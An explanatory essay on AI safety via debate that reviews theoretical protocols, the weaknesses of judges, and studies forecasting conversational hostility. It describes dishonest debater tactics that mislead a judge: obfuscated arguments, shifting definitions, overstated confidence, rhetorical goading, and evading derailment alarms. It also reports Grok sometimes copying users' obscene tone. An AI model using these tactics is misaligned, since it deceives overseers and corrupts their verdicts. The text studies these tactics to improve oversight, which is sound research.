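Complexity theorists group problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A polynomial-time judge alone can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI may also propose a solution for the judge to check, the pair can answer those in NP, which includes puzzles like sudoku, where checking a solution is easy but finding one may be hard.

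Irving and colleagues proved that with two debaters, a polynomial number of turns and optimal play, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether Black can force a win from a given position in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

Counting prime numbers illustrates the method. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are 25. At each step, she has to split the range in two and give a count for each part. Her counts must add up to the total she is defending, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong count, and the debate continues on that part of the range.

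| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 89–90, 1 in 91 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 | The judge checks whether 91 is prime |

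After six splits, the only number still in dispute is 91, which is not prime because it equals 7 × 13. The judge has only added pairs of numbers and checked one number. Doubling the range adds one split, so a debate about all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take about 100 splits. If Alice had said 25, she could have answered every challenge truthfully, and Bob could not have won.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Their debaters argue about the output of a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the result of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which total 23 bits (zeros or ones) for a circuit with about a million gates.

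### The premise that rhetoric attacks

The PSPACE theorem is about a judge that the theorist gets to choose. Irving and colleagues represent the judge as a function H, which takes the question q and the debaters' statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and returns 1 if Alice wins. Alice has a winning strategy if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice can open with a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a next statement, and so on until H returns 1. For every problem in PSPACE, some H makes this formula true exactly when the correct answer is yes.

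Developers can't choose H so freely, because they have to work with people or existing models. Suppose a particular accusation makes a judge side with Alice whatever Bob replies. The formula is then true for every question, and Alice can always win by making the accusation. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to that judge.

Later papers represent human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. The question is the oracle's only input, so its answer can't depend on who is arguing or how angrily. A real judge would have to meet the same condition and decide the last claim correctly whatever the tone. Suppose Alice adds that only an idiot would doubt that 91 is prime. A judge who divides 91 by 7 will see that she is wrong, but one who goes by her confidence may give her the point. Narrowing the dispute to a single claim saves the judge a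 lot of work, but it also means that this one mistake would give Alice the entire count.

The oracle in these models never sees the transcript, which suggests a possible defence against escalating rhetoric. Developers could show the judge only the last claim, posed as a question such as "Is 91 prime?" This works for arithmetic, but it works less well when the claim contains terms that the debaters defined earlier, because the judge then needs some of the transcript to understand it.

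Irving and colleagues knew that real judges might not meet their model's assumptions. They noted that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and they expected debaters to try to influence this bias. Their suggested remedies included majority votes, better instructions and training for judges. A majority vote helps if judges make independent mistakes, but judges who all respond to the same insult will mostly make the same mistakes.

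They also saw a problem with the rule that refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. If a debater makes one weak point and one emotionally convincing point, the judge may still believe the emotional one after the opponent shows that the weak one is misleading. But emotion may not always hurt. They cite a 2011 study by Goel and Vartanian in which strong negative emotions made people less prone to judge arguments by their conclusions.

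*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* relaxes the assumption of a perfect judge for conversations with a single model. Whether the model's answer is accepted depends only on the checks it has passed, and each check has a bounded chance of letting a false claim through. To protect against escalation, that bound would have to hold when the model is as persuasive as it can be, so measuring it on calm, neutral text wouldn't be enough.

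### Evasive debaters and cross-examination

*Debate update*, a 2020 write-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests, many of them on physics questions, in which people served as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters avoided giving precise answers and steered the debate away from the weak parts of their arguments, so the dispute never narrowed to a final claim the judge could check.

Barnes and Christiano responded by giving the debate a fixed structure. Each debater makes a set of claims, the opponent may object to them, and the next round is about one disputed claim. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so changing the subject no longer helps a debater.

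Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. In the earlier debate about whether a program can safely load pickle files, the proposer might say that the program opens files only from "trusted users". If the critic objects that anybody can register as a user, the proposer replies that "trusted" means users whom staff have vetted. If the critic instead objects that staff don't vet anybody, the proposer replies that "trusted" just means registered. Each answer sounds fine by itself, and the judge may not notice that the proposer needs both meanings at once.

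Barnes and Christiano added *cross-examination* to stop this. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the copies consistently answer that "trusted" means registered, the critic attacks the step from registered to safe. If their answers differ, the critic can quote the contradiction to the judge. Cross-examination serves much the same purpose as Walton's dark-side commitments, because it forces a debater to state what its argument relied on. In theory, it also extends debate from problems in PSPACE to those in NEXP, which include problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check.

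Cross-examination catches debaters that contradict themselves. A debater that is consistently abusive has nothing to fear from it.

Barnes and Christiano found a remedy for one kind of escalation, overstated certainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the overconfident one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever turns out to be closer, the overconfident debater wins 98 times out of 100. They therefore used a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best average score to a debater that reports its real probability. Under a logarithmic rule, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points on its opponent when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09. But this only works if the debaters state their confidence as a number and somebody can establish whether the claim was true, so it doesn't penalize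 a debater for overstating certainty with words like "obviously".

### Obfuscated arguments

Even with these repairs, Barnes and Christiano found a dishonest strategy they couldn't block. The dishonest debater makes an *obfuscated argument*, which has a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable amount of time.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but a dishonest debater can still claim that it is by picking some number X and saying that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would need to be able to factor the number to reliably tell which one to challenge. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always tell which half contained the lie, but here he would have to guess at every split and would almost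 certainly fail to find it.

The honest debater's proof may also be long, and the dishonest debater can say that it must contain an error too. The judge then sees two complicated arguments, and each debater insists that the other's is flawed. Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example would cause trouble, because the honest debater could probably explain why factors are so much harder to find than errors in a short proof. But as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They did this by repeatedly adding plausible sub-claims that each had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong.

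An obfuscated argument can be polite. It works because its flaw is hard to find, so a judge immune to tone would be no better at dealing with it. Goading can work even when the flaw is easy to find and the opponent has pointed it out, because the judge gives the insult more weight than the flaw.

The original PSPACE theorem avoided the problem by assuming that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people could check, which loses much of the benefit of narrowing.

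### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) also narrows the dispute to smaller claims, but gives the second debater an easier job. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into sub-claims. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she got the direction right, her reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error. In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining claim.

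Suppose Alice has hidden one false sub-claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob can tell which it is. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

The cost is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many sub-claims. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims have only small effects on the conclusion. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. If two thirds of studies say that a drug works and the conclusion goes by the majority,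 ρ is 4. If a proof has 1,000 steps and every one has to be right, ρ is 1,000. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability, which had undermined the main theorem.)

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proved a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice says which sub-claims are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them or picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

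Suppose Alice says that two thirds of studies support the drug, when most don't. At least a quarter of the studies she counts as supportive must then be wrong, so if her opponent Bob picks one of them at random, he finds a false claim at least a quarter of the time. With three levels of sub-claims like this, Bob catches her in at least one of every 64 debates on average, and over 300 debates his chance of catching her at least once is above 99%. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking everything would take almost a million checks. Li and colleagues showed that honesty is a *dominant strategy* in this game, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does.

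Both protocols end by consulting the oracle, so neither does anything about tone. If an insult can change the oracle's answer, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, since Alice can lie and then use bluster to sway the oracle on the claim that Bob was right to pick. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) also point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict doesn't fix how the debaters framed the evidence.

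It is also unclear whether models in training would find the honest strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. They rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities, and the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge and took a majority vote over several checks. The agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges.

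The judges in that experiment were much stronger than the debaters, the reverse of the situation debate is meant for. Weak debaters are therefore a much more likely explanation for the failure than weak judges. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to produce a valid probability. Guan and Hou argue that model size is not the whole problem, and that the game's incentives don't match what gradient-based training can learn. They may be right, but showing it would require repeating the experiment with much larger models.

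### Judge error in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues' safety-case sketch distinguishes a judge's random errors, which should average out over training, from systematic errors, which won't. Its examples of systematic errors are misjudgments of claims that play on human biases or emotions.

Errors caused by escalation are systematic because debaters choose when to escalate. A debater can exploit a judge who reliably responds to insults, but not the random mistakes of a tired judge.

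UK AISI suggests measuring the judge's errors in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as maths, but accepts that the results may not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, developers could check for known biases but might miss unknown ones. How low the systematic error needs to be is an open question. Since the plan is to train a model that simulates human judges, developers would also have to show that the simulation is accurate.

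The sketch covers only questions about AI research and development, on the expectation that they involve less moral and emotional bias. The questions themselves may, but goading can bring emotion into a debate about anything. Another proposal is to let debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge. This could keep out a loaded topic but not an insult, which a debater can attach to any claim, even one about whether 91 is prime.

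### A simple model of escalation

In a simple model with illustrative numbers, a judge's weakness for rhetoric gives both debaters an incentive to escalate. One debater is honest and has better evidence. The judge's *log-odds* for the honest side are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing, so 0 means an even chance. They start at 1, which reflects the honest side's lead in evidence. They rise by 1.5 if the honest side escalates and fall by 1.5 if its opponent does. If both escalate, the evidence lead also halves to 0.5, because the debaters use their limited words on each other.

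| | Opponent stays calm | Opponent escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side stays calm | 1, so it wins 73% | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it wins 38% |
| Honest side escalates | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so it wins 92% | 0.5 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.5, so it wins 62% |

Each side does better by escalating, whatever the other side does. Escalating raises the honest side's chance of winning from 73% to 92% against a calm opponent and from 38% to 62% against one that escalates. It raises the dishonest side's chance from 27% to 62% against a calm opponent and from 8% to 38% against one that escalates. So both escalate, and the judge is right 62% of the time, compared with 73% if both stayed calm.

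The overseer bears that loss. If developers train one model to play both sides equally often, it wins half of its debates whether both debaters escalate or neither does, so its average reward doesn't change. But when both escalate, the overseer gets a wrong verdict in 38 debates out of 100 instead of 27. The debaters also have no reason to agree not to escalate, because the dishonest side wins more often when both do.

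How much the judge is swayed determines who escalates. Let the weight on escalation be w instead of 1.5:

| Weight w | Who escalates | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Both sides | 62% |
| 0.75 | Both sides | 62% |
| 0.25 | Only the dishonest side | 68% |
| 0 | Neither side has a reason to | 73% |
| −0.25 | Neither side | 73% |

If its opponent is already escalating, the honest side gains w by escalating too but loses 0.5 of its evidence lead, so it escalates only if w is above 0.5. The dishonest side gains from escalating whenever w is above zero. Making the judge less easily swayed will therefore restrain the honest side first. The dishonest side still has an incentive to escalate until escalation has no effect on the judge or counts against whoever uses it.

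Increasing the weight above 0.5 does not make the judge less accurate, because the two sides' escalation cancels out. Accuracy falls only because escalating takes away from the evidence, and without that loss it would return to 73%. This depends on both sides being equally good at escalating. If the dishonest side's escalation had a weight of 2 and the honest side's stayed at 1.5, both would still escalate and the judge would be right only half the time.

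Developers could try to cancel the effect with a penalty. Subtracting 1.5 from the log-odds of any side that escalates would reduce the weight to zero, and a slightly larger penalty would make it best for both sides to stay calm. Irving and colleagues' idea of replacing win-or-lose verdicts with graded scores wouldn't be enough, because it discourages gambles that lower a debater's average result, and in this model escalation raises that average. The penalty also has to fall on the right debater. If the judge mistakes a blunt but well-supported refutation for escalation, a calm, honest side loses 1.5 from its log-odds, and its chance of beating a calm opponent drops from 73% to 38%.

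## What studies of human conversations show about predicting hostility

Anyone who wants to penalise escalation, or stop it before it spoils a debate, first has to recognise it. Since 2018, researchers have studied a similar problem in online discussions between people by trying to forecast *derailment*, the point at which a civil conversation turns into a personal attack. (Van Eemeren's "derailed" moves are a broader category, since they can be polite.) Because these discussions have no judge and usually no known right answer, the studies can show how predictable hostility is, but not whether it makes a judge's verdict worse.

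### Warning signs in the first exchange

*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) looked for warning signs of personal attacks in a conversation's first comment and first reply. It used Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Only about 1% of comments there are antisocial, so the researchers used a toxicity classifier to pick out likely attacks from roughly 50 million conversations. Three crowdworkers then read each candidate, and the researchers kept it only if all three saw a personal attack at the end. They dropped conversations whose earlier comments the crowdworkers found rude.

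Some topics, such as politics and religion, attract more hostility than others, and a model could score well just by recognising them. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues paired each derailed conversation with a civil one from the same talk page. Their final dataset had 1,270 conversations, averaging 4.6 comments each.

One pair comes from the page about the Dyatlov Pass incident, in which nine hikers died in the Urals in 1959. In the conversation that derailed, an editor began by asking why the article didn't mention a theory about foreign agents. Another editor asked whether that meant putting a bad source in the article. In the other conversation, an editor asked whether a newspaper was reliable, since "it seems" that most of the article relied on it. Another editor replied that it was probably as reliable as any other mainstream paper.

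In the dataset, direct questions, sentences starting with "you" and challenges to an article's facts were more common in the opening comments of conversations that derailed. Greetings, thanks, hedges such as "it seems" and offers to work together were more common in the opening comments of conversations that stayed civil. In the first reply, sentences starting with "you" were again linked to derailing, while those starting with "I" or "we" were linked to staying civil.

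To test how well these signs predict derailment, the researchers gave a simple statistical model the first exchange from each conversation in a pair and had it pick the conversation that would derail. Guessing would be right half the time. The model was right 61.6% of the time using politeness and the type of opening comment, and 64.9% when it also had the toxicity scores. Human volunteers, judging 100 pairs by a majority vote of three, were right 72% of the time. The signs also helped predict later attacks, as the model using politeness and opening type was right 67.4% of the time when the attack came after the fourth comment.

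These findings are correlations, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A blunt question may provoke an attack, or an editor who is already irritated may both ask blunt questions and attack people. If irritation is the cause, teaching a debater to say "please" would remove the warning sign without making attacks less likely.

### Forecasting as a conversation unfolds

A moderator needs a forecast that changes as new comments arrive. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) introduces CRAFT, a model that updates its estimate of the risk of derailment after every comment. One of the paper's examples is an argument between two editors over the dates of a Belgian political crisis. No single comment is outright offensive, and the tension is apparent only from the sequence, in which one editor keeps asking for a source and the other keeps giving dismissive answers.

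CRAFT has one neural network that encodes each comment and another that combines the encodings in order. It first learned how conversations usually go by predicting replies in a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil then trained it on an enlarged set of 4,188 labelled conversations. After each comment, CRAFT estimates the risk of an attack and raises an alarm if the risk crosses a threshold. The alarm counts as correct if an attack follows.

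CRAFT correctly predicted whether a Wikipedia conversation would lead to an attack 66.5% of the time, and its correct alarms came an average of three comments before the attack. But it raised an alarm in 44.1% of the conversations that stayed civil. The researchers shuffled the comments before an alarm to check whether CRAFT used their order, and the alarm disappeared in about a fifth of cases.

The researchers also tested CRAFT on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. This is probably the closest human data in this field to an oversight debate. They counted a conversation as derailed if a moderator had removed a comment for being rude or hostile. On 6,842 conversations, again in pairs, CRAFT was 63.4% accurate and raised false alarms in half of the civil ones.

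Moderators' decisions only roughly indicate when a conversation turns hostile. In *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) used a toxicity classifier and found toxic language before the last turn in 31.9% of the ChangeMyView conversations, compared with 0.1% of the Wikipedia ones. Some successful forecasts on ChangeMyView may therefore reflect hostility that had already begun.

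Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard also tried to get earlier warnings. CRAFT had trained on each conversation up to the comment before the attack, but in use it has to forecast much earlier. They therefore trained another language model, BERT, on shorter versions of each conversation as well as the full one. On Wikipedia, the share of its forecasts that came only on the last comment before the attack fell from 17.5% to 7.5%, with little loss of accuracy. On ChangeMyView, accuracy fell to 56.5%, not much better than guessing, probably because each badly labelled conversation now produced several bad training examples.

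### How accurate forecasters are now

*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu et al., 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 ChangeMyView conversations. CRAFT was right 62.8% of the time and raised false alarms in 55.5% of civil conversations. The most accurate model, Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B, was right 71.0% of the time and raised false alarms in 34.2% of civil conversations. It predicted 76.1% of the attacks, on average 3.9 comments before they happened.

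So replacing a small 2019 network with a far larger language model raised accuracy by just eight percentage points. But the largest model in the comparison had only 14 billion parameters, and models have improved a great deal since, so the result doesn't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

Tran and colleagues also measured whether models withdraw a forecast of derailment when a conversation calms down. Gemma 2 changed its forecast from derailment back to calm in 15% of conversations. The change was correct in 8.4% of all conversations and wrong in 6.6%, so it was right only slightly more than half the time. An overseer who waited for the model to signal that a debate had recovered would often be misled.

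Results on GitHub, where programmers discuss software, look much better. In *Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025), a language model summarised how the participants in a thread were treating each other, leaving out the technical content. It was then prompted to estimate, from the summary alone, the probability that the thread would turn toxic. With the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 32B, this method caught 86% of 159 toxic threads and raised false alarms on 8 of 207 civil ones (about 4%). On 308 threads from another research group, it caught 85% of the toxic threads, and the false alarm rate rose to about 7%.

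A live alarm might not do as well, for three reasons. Imran and colleagues made one forecast per thread, using everything up to the first toxic comment, while the Reddit models could raise a false alarm after every comment. The civil GitHub threads were ordinary threads from the same projects, and many probably contained no dispute. The researchers also left out 34 toxic threads in which the toxicity came without warning. If the forecaster had missed all of those, it would have caught 71% of the toxic threads instead of 86%.

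### Estimating the risk and raising the alarm

Most forecasters raise an alarm as soon as the estimated risk crosses a threshold. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) argues that this combines two separate tasks, estimating the risk and deciding whether to act on it. A tense conversation may recover, so it can be worth waiting for another comment.

The idea came from watching people do the task. Nine volunteers played a game in which they revealed ChangeMyView conversations one comment at a time and could raise an alarm at any point. By the second round, they were about as accurate overall as Gemma 2. They raised false alarms in 15.6% of civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the model, but they also caught fewer of the attacks (55.6%).

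The volunteers were better than Gemma 2 at recognising tension that would pass. The estimated risk fell right after only 24% of their alarms, compared with 61% of the model's. Caution alone doesn't explain the difference, because on average the volunteers raised alarms at moments that Gemma 2 rated as less risky than the moments when it raised its own. With nine volunteers and 84 conversations, the exact figures are uncertain, though the gap in false alarms is large.

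Kim and colleagues then designed the forecaster to wait in a similar way. When the risk crosses the threshold, a second language model writes ten possible next comments, and the forecaster estimates the risk after each. If at least eight of the ten bring the risk back below the threshold, the system waits. In a conversation about Leonardo DiCaprio's relationships, for example, someone asked whether the previous speaker thought people shouldn't be allowed to call DiCaprio creepy. This looked like a taunt, but nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the system waited. The person later explained that they had been trying to understand the other speaker's view.

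Waiting cut the false alarm rate from 34.3% to 26.7% and left accuracy at 70.9%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 76.1% to 68.4%. A stricter threshold had much the same effect, catching 66.8% of attacks at the same false alarm rate. The simulations therefore added less than two percentage points to the share of attacks caught. Distinguishing risk from the decision to act is still useful, because the right time to act depends on what the alarm triggers.

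### Why most alarms would be false

All the Wikipedia and ChangeMyView tests used equal numbers of derailed and civil conversations. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil pointed out that derailment is much rarer in practice. At the same error rates, a much larger share of alarms would therefore be false.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 debates derail, and that an alarm catches 70% of them and misfires on 30% of the rest. It gives 35 true alarms (70% of 50) and 285 false ones (30% of 950). About one alarm in nine is correct, and 15 debates derail without warning. The table applies the rates from the studies to the same 1,000 debates.

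| Forecaster | Derailments caught | Civil conversations flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 70% | 30% | 35 | 285 | 11% |
| Gemma 2, fixed threshold | 76.1% | 34.3% | 38 | 326 | 10% |
| Gemma 2, waiting for likely recoveries | 68.4% | 26.7% | 34 | 254 | 12% |
| Human volunteers, second round | 55.6% | 15.6% | 28 | 148 | 16% |
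| GitHub forecaster on outside threads | 84.6% | 7.4% | 42 | 70 | 38% |

Even the GitHub forecaster would raise more false alarms than correct ones. For half its alarms to be correct, a forecaster that catches 70% of derailments could raise false alarms in no more than 3.7% of civil debates.

Nobody knows how often AI debates would derail, and the rate would depend on how developers trained the debaters. If half the debates in the example derailed, 70% of the alarms would be correct, with 350 true and 150 false. But an overseer would then notice the problem by reading a few transcripts. The alarm is least reliable when derailment is rare, which is also when an overseer most needs help finding it.

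### From human conversations to AI debates

Models that forecast hostility often do worse in a new setting, even when they only move from one group of people to another. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, trained models on Wikipedia, ChangeMyView or GitHub and tested them on the other two. They used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to the derailed and civil groups and is 50 for random guessing. The best model trained on ChangeMyView scored 61.5 on Wikipedia, close to the 62.5 of the best model trained on Wikipedia itself. But on ChangeMyView, the best model trained on Wikipedia scored 51.2, and the best trained on GitHub scored 36.2.

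Part of the problem was that a threshold that suited one site was wrong for another. In every transfer, the models still ranked conversations by risk better than chance. Yuan and colleagues improved most of the transfers by also training models to recognise the purpose of each comment, such as criticising or complaining, so that the models depended less on a site's vocabulary. Someone who moved a forecaster to AI debates would probably have to set a new threshold, which would require labelled debates.

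The label records whether one person attacked another, and a new threshold wouldn't change that. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard note that personal attacks are only one way for a conversation to derail. The failure that matters in an oversight debate is that the debaters stop giving the judge evidence, and no dataset in these studies records that.

Debaters are also supposed to oppose each other, so normal behaviour can look like a warning sign. The table applies the signals from Wikipedia to the earlier example of counting the multiples of 3 or 5. The critic attacks the wrong answer, 53, in the first three rows and the right answer, 47, in the last two.

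| Feature | What it signalled on Wikipedia | What a critic might write | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Trouble | "Why did you count 15 twice?" | Points to the error |
| Sentence starting with "you" | Trouble | "You never subtracted the overlap." | Points to the error |
| Challenge to a fact | Trouble | "The total is 47, not 53." | States the right answer |
| Thanks | Safety | "Thank you for such a clear solution." | None |
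| Hedge | Safety | "It seems that seven numbers may be in both lists." | Misleading, because there are six |

A forecaster using these features would flag the critic that is right and pass the one that is wrong. An even more awkward example comes from GitHub, where Imran and colleagues found that reasoning words such as "because" and "since" appeared in 70.4% of the comments where a thread began to go wrong, compared with 61.4% of ordinary comments. In a technical argument between people, a careful justification can be a sign that someone is losing patience, but in an oversight debate the judge needs it.

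ChangeMyView is somewhat comparable to AI debate because it is also oppositional by design. Forecasters do better than chance there, so they can tell some forceful arguments from the start of a fight. But they were trained on conversations between people, who can feel insulted. A language model may not react to an insult in the same way, and there is no evidence on this in the derailment datasets, which contain no AI participants.

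### AI systems in public arguments

The best evidence on how a deployed model responds to provocation comes from X, where anyone can bring the chatbot Grok into a public conversation. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected more than a million posts from 182,707 such threads between March and October 2025. Users often asked Grok to settle political arguments, so it acted as a judge as well as a participant.

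When users tried to provoke Grok, it usually gave a neutral or playful reply and moved on to something harmless. It rarely confronted them or refused to answer. One user called it an "unsouled machine", told it to shut up, and asked how a cartoon character would deal with an antisemitic conspiracy. A person might well have answered the insult, but Grok replied that it wasn't there to argue, described how the character would protect her kingdom, and added that the conspiracy had no place in the story.

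Migliarini and colleagues found this pattern by reading threads and don't report how often it occurred. They also found exceptions. A toxicity classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%), including 150 for obscenity, the largest group. In many of those 150, the user had been swearing or had asked Grok to play a character, and Grok copied the tone. The true rate may be higher, because X could have removed the worst replies before the researchers collected them.

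In one of the flagged exchanges, a user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water and then swore at Grok. Grok swore too, but it also explained that heat acts on the proteins in muscle. A derailment label would record only that Grok's tone got worse, not that its explanation stayed intact.

Grok had nothing to win in these conversations. A debater rewarded for beating its opponent has more reason to retaliate if judges respond to retaliation. Deflecting hostility can also leave an objection unanswered. If the critic writes "You can't count, and 15 is in both lists," a cheerful change of subject avoids the quarrel but doesn't address whether 15 is in both lists.

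A second source is Moltbook, which *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes as a Reddit-style site restricted to AI agents that launched in January 2026. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared discussions there with human discussions and with simulated ones among AI agents that had human-like personas. The human discussions were the most toxic and those on Moltbook the least. *Form Without Function* (2026) found almost no downvotes on the site and no sign that agents enforce community norms.

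This is weak evidence that AI agents stay calm when left to themselves, because Moltbook has little sustained argument that could derail. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied nine days of activity by 27,269 agents and classed 88.8% of the comments as shallow. Only 4.1% of the links between agents ran in both directions, so agents rarely answered those who replied to them. Some posts may also come from people or simple bots, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026).

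Grok and Moltbook both suggest that a model's default response to hostility is milder than a person's, though neither shows what happens when two AI systems argue for several rounds and only one can win. If the default is milder, forecasters trained on human conversations would predict too many quarrels between AI debaters, and the share of false alarms could be even higher than in the calculation above. The default matters much less when developers instruct a model to be hostile.

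### What a forecaster could do in a debate

On human platforms, the usual proposal is to alert a moderator when a discussion is predicted to turn hostile. Tran and colleagues describe ConvoWizard, a tool that instead shows participants how likely their discussion is to derail and whether the reply they are drafting would increase that risk. Kim and colleagues cite a user study in which 62% of participants said false alarms were common. Imran and colleagues suggest sending automatic reminders about civility at moderate risk and alerting a moderator at high risk, but they left a live trial to future work.

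In an oversight debate, an alarm could alert a human moderator, end the round or flag the transcript for review. A false alarm would do different harm in each case. With the rates in the example, a moderator would be called to 320 debates out of 1,000 and find a real problem in 35. Ending the round would cut short 285 debates that were going well. It would also let a debater with a losing case escape by insulting its opponent until the alarm stopped the debate. To prevent that, the overseer would have to send the judge whatever evidence the debaters had already given, or count the round against the debater that set off the alarm.

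Flagging transcripts for review is the use that best tolerates prediction errors. A reviewer who read the 320 flagged transcripts would find 35 of the 50 derailed debates, while 320 transcripts picked at random would contain about 16. But no forecast is needed once the debate is over, because detecting derailment from the whole transcript, including any insults, is easier than predicting it.

Forecasting hostility is useful only if acting early prevents some loss. On Wikipedia, it can spare an editor from abuse and keep volunteers from leaving. An AI debate, by contrast, is easy to rerun, and the overseer can discard a bad one before any judge sees it. Many debates are also too short for early warnings. In the proposer-critic format that Kenton and colleagues used, the critic writes only one critique. Even the three rounds in Khan and colleagues' experiment leave little time for a warning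 that typically comes about four comments before the hostility.

In longer debates, simulating the next comment could work better than it does with people. Kim and colleagues had to use a language model to guess what a stranger on Reddit might write, but an overseer could have each actual debater write its next turn ten times from the same point. If eight of the ten replies returned to the evidence, the overseer could let the debate continue with one of those. A tool like ConvoWizard would be even simpler to use, since a debater can rewrite a hostile draft in seconds, before anyone else sees it. With either method, the overseer should check that the calmer reply still contains the objection.

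None of these forecasting studies tested an alarm on debates between AI systems. A useful test would take debates on questions with known answers and compare how often the judge was wrong in flagged and unflagged debates. If the error rates were the same, the alarm would be detecting rudeness but not helping to predict the judge's mistakes. The test should also include debaters trained to evade the alarm, since they could easily add thanks and hedges to avoid being flagged.

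## Simulations in which one AI agent is hostile or overconfident

Grok and the agents on Moltbook mostly stayed calm, but nobody had instructed them to be rude. Other researchers have made one AI agent hostile, stubborn or misleading and measured how the other agents responded. Most of these experiments had no judge, so they mainly show how escalation affects an opponent.

### Debates with a toxic agent

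In *The High Cost of Incivility*, Mangold (2025) wanted to estimate how much time rudeness wastes at work without exposing people to it. In each debate, two agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B argued for and against a proposal, such as banning beauty contests or lowering the voting age to 16. Each turn, an agent either gave a new argument or replied "convinced". Because agents sometimes conceded without using that word, a third model checked after each exchange whether the two agreed. The debate ended once they agreed.

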